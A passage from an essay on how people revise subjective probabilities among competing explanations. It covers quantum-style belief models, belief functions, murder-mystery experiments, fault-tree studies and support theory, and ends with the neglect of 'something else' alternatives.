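Other answers also suggest that the students used zero loosely. When they updated, 38% lowered at least one suspect to zero, although one person's motive can't prove somebody else innocent. The simpler reading, that a stated zero means "very unlikely", therefore seems right. If so, the psychologist who says telepathy has no chance of being real may be easier to persuade than a true zero would imply.

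### Beliefs as arrows

Basieva and colleagues prefer a model that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but not its physics. It represents a person's beliefs as an arrow of length 1 in a space with one axis for each suspect. Each suspect's probability is the square of the arrow's extent along that suspect's axis. When the person learns something, the model projects the arrow onto a new direction, like a shadow falling on a line, and then stretches it back to length 1.

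Suppose a detective gives the gardener and the burglar 50% each and Chad zero. The arrow then points halfway between the gardener's axis and the burglar's. If the new evidence corresponds to the direction halfway between the burglar's axis and Chad's, the arrow turns to that direction. Chad goes from zero to 50% in one step, the burglar stays at 50%, and the gardener drops to zero. If evidence could only keep or remove whole axes, as an alibi does, the model would agree with Bayes' rule and Chad would stay at zero.

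The model is weak because Basieva and colleagues chose the direction after seeing the students' answers. Some direction will connect any probabilities before and after, provided that at least one suspect has a positive probability both times. The model would therefore have described a jump to 3% just as well as the jump to 34%. Basieva and colleagues present it only as an illustration that the quantum rules allow large jumps, and leave a proper model of how evidence changes beliefs for later.

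Another possible explanation comes from the theory of *belief functions*, which the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976. In this theory, people can assign belief to a group without dividing it among the members. A student might give the burglar 50%, the gardener and the cleaner 40% between them, and everyone else 10% as a group. The student would give Chad, a member of that last group, zero on his own, but evidence against him could move the group's whole 10% to him. The simple version of the theory doesn't fit the results, though it is a natural way to think about unlikely suspects. Under it, Chad could not rise above 10% and the other groups would keep their shares, but the cleaner's average fell from 28% to 16%.

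### One suspect at a time

The software in those experiments checked that the answers added up to 100. Without such a check, people often change one probability and leave the rest alone. In a 1985 study by Lori Robinson and Reid Hastie, people solving murder mysteries often did this even when a clue cleared a suspect completely. If one of four equally likely suspects has an alibi, each of the others should go from 25% to 33%. If they stay at 25%, the probabilities add up to only 75%.

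Van Wallendael and Hastie (1990) reported three more experiments in *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes*, with 40, 120 and 120 students. (Van Wallendael published the earlier study under the name Robinson.) The students read a short mystery, received clues one at a time and rated every suspect from 0 to 100 after each clue. They knew that exactly one suspect was guilty, and they could see all their ratings together and correct them.

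In the first experiment, 35% of the clues that changed any rating changed only the rating of the suspect they were about. If the ratings had followed the rules of probability, every rise for that suspect would have come with an equal total fall for the others, giving a correlation of −1. The actual correlations ranged from about −0.06 to −0.42. In the second experiment, 47% of the revisions did not balance in this way. Students in the first experiment fairly often accused one suspect at 90% while rating another at 80% or 85%.

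Van Wallendael and Hastie think the students treated each suspect as a separate question. If so, clearing one suspect should not make the case seem closer to a solution. As this predicts, students who received an alibi clue asked for about as many clues on each remaining suspect as students who didn't. This is weak evidence, because the students may have realized the case was now easier and decided to be surer before naming the killer. The third experiment introduced clues about several suspects at once, but these made little difference.

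People seem to balance their probabilities better when only two possibilities remain, as earlier studies had found. In the first experiment, the correlation was strongest among students whose alibi clue left two suspects. Ratings in the second experiment also became more balanced as clues accumulated, perhaps because the students had mentally dropped some suspects.

Van Wallendael and Hastie suggest that the habit may come from everyday life, where people rarely have a complete list of possibilities. This is a weaker justification than it seems, because even when the list is incomplete, clearing a suspect who had a 20% probability should normally raise the probability of every remaining explanation by a quarter, including "somebody else".

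### What the mechanics left out

"Other persons" in the jewellery story covered everyone else in the town, yet 67% of the students in the first experiment and 73% in the second gave it a probability of zero. They may have assumed that the thief would be one of the story's characters. But people also neglect unlisted causes of a car breakdown, where that assumption doesn't apply.

In *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of their 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches to test how people handle unlisted alternatives. Their trees showed why a car might not start, with four to eight branches such as "battery charge insufficient", "fuel system defective" and "all other problems". Both college students and experienced garage mechanics were quite insensitive to what a tree left out.

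*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes the test with mechanics. One group saw a tree with seven branches and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among them. Another group saw the same tree with three branches removed. This group should have put all the breakdowns from the missing branches under "all other problems", but that category grew by only half as much as it should have. Non-mechanics did worse.

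Suppose the first group put 60 breakdowns under the three causes that both groups saw, 30 under the three that the second group didn't see, and 10 under "all other problems". The second group should then put 40 under "all other problems". If that category grows by only half of the missing 30, it gets 25, and the other 15 go to the listed causes, which rise from 60 to 75 without any new evidence about cars.

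The mechanics must have known about most of the missing causes, so ignorance can't explain the result. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate three other explanations. People may not think of a cause that they can't see on the page (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and, for example, count a loose battery cable under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). That trust would be reasonable for a student, but much less so for a mechanic who knows that cars often fail for reasons the tree doesn't show.

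Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. Splitting telepathy into ten kinds had a similar effect in the earlier example, but only because every explanation got an equal prior. The mechanics and students could choose any numbers, but the way the tree was divided still affected their answers.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description A has some *support*, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is:

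P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that a general description usually gets less support than its parts do together. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use the example of homicide. "Homicide" has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", which has no more than the combined support of the two parts when people judge them separately. Spelling out the parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make them take known possibilities more seriously.

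Suppose four suspects each have a support of 1. When someone judges the first suspect, the alternative is "one of the others", a general description. If they discount it by half, its support is 1.5 instead of 3, and the first suspect's probability is 1/2.5, or 40%. The same holds for each suspect, so the four probabilities add up to 160%. With two suspects, "not the first" means the second, so there is nothing to discount and each gets 50%. The theory therefore explains why the totals in the murder mysteries were inflated except when only two suspects remained. It also explains the fault tree results, where "all other problems" is the general description and gets too little support.

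Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 115 students and staff at Stanford. The researchers told them that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, named one course the student had taken, and asked for the probability of each major separately. All but 7 gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Other researchers have found totals above 100% among doctors and options traders. Shafer's theory of belief functions can't explain this, because it implies totals of at most 100%.

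The Stanford judges' probabilities for the four majors had a higher total when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which suit any of the majors, than when it was French literature or modern physics. In Bayesian updating, evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well leaves their probabilities unchanged, and because exactly one major had to be right, the total should have been 100% for every course. To explain the higher totals, Koehler and colleagues propose that people discount the alternatives more heavily when the hypothesis they are judging has more support.

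| Support for the leading hypothesis | Total support for the alternatives | Discount on the alternatives | Leading hypothesis without the discount | Leading hypothesis with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 60% | 79% |

In this invented example, the stronger hypothesis takes about half of the probability that its alternatives should have had. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, suggest how this could happen. Someone judging whether a popular politician will be re-elected may think of reasons the politician could lose, such as a scandal, without asking why each challenger might win. For a weak candidate, going through the rivals one by one is more natural.

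Support theory implies that the probabilities of two exclusive possibilities always add up to 100%. Many experiments have found this, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals above and below 100% and proposes an extension of the theory to allow for them. These totals are a problem for the theory's formula, but the broader finding that people give too little weight to alternatives doesn't depend on it. McKenzie notes that psychologists have used this tendency to explain overconfidence and hindsight bias.

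### Judging "something else"

These experiments can't settle how people *should* reason. If students rate two suspects at 90% and 85% when only one can be guilty, they have made a mistake, however common it is. If people do sometimes jump from a real zero to 50%, that doesn't show whether the evidence justified the jump.

The fault-tree study doesn't show which group of mechanics was closer to the truth, because it compared the groups' answers with each other and not with records of breakdowns. A more detailed tree isn't always more accurate. If people give every listed cause at least 1%, a list of a hundred trivial causes will use up all the probability.

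But the two groups' answers can't both be right, and people consistently neglect unlisted causes. This is a reason to expect that people will usually set a catch-all too low, especially when they already have a well-supported favourite. Savage relied on this kind of judgement when he told Barnard that "something else" usually has a very small prior. We should expect the largest underestimate from a scientist who gives it 5% after years of collecting evidence for one theory.

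This prediction goes beyond the evidence, because the mechanics' missing branches were causes they knew, while a scientist's catch-all also contains theories that nobody has formulated. It is hard to see why people would give more weight to possibilities they can't imagine than to familiar ones they have overlooked. The mechanics' error is also easy to correct by showing them the full tree, but nobody can show a scientist the theories that have yet to be formulated.
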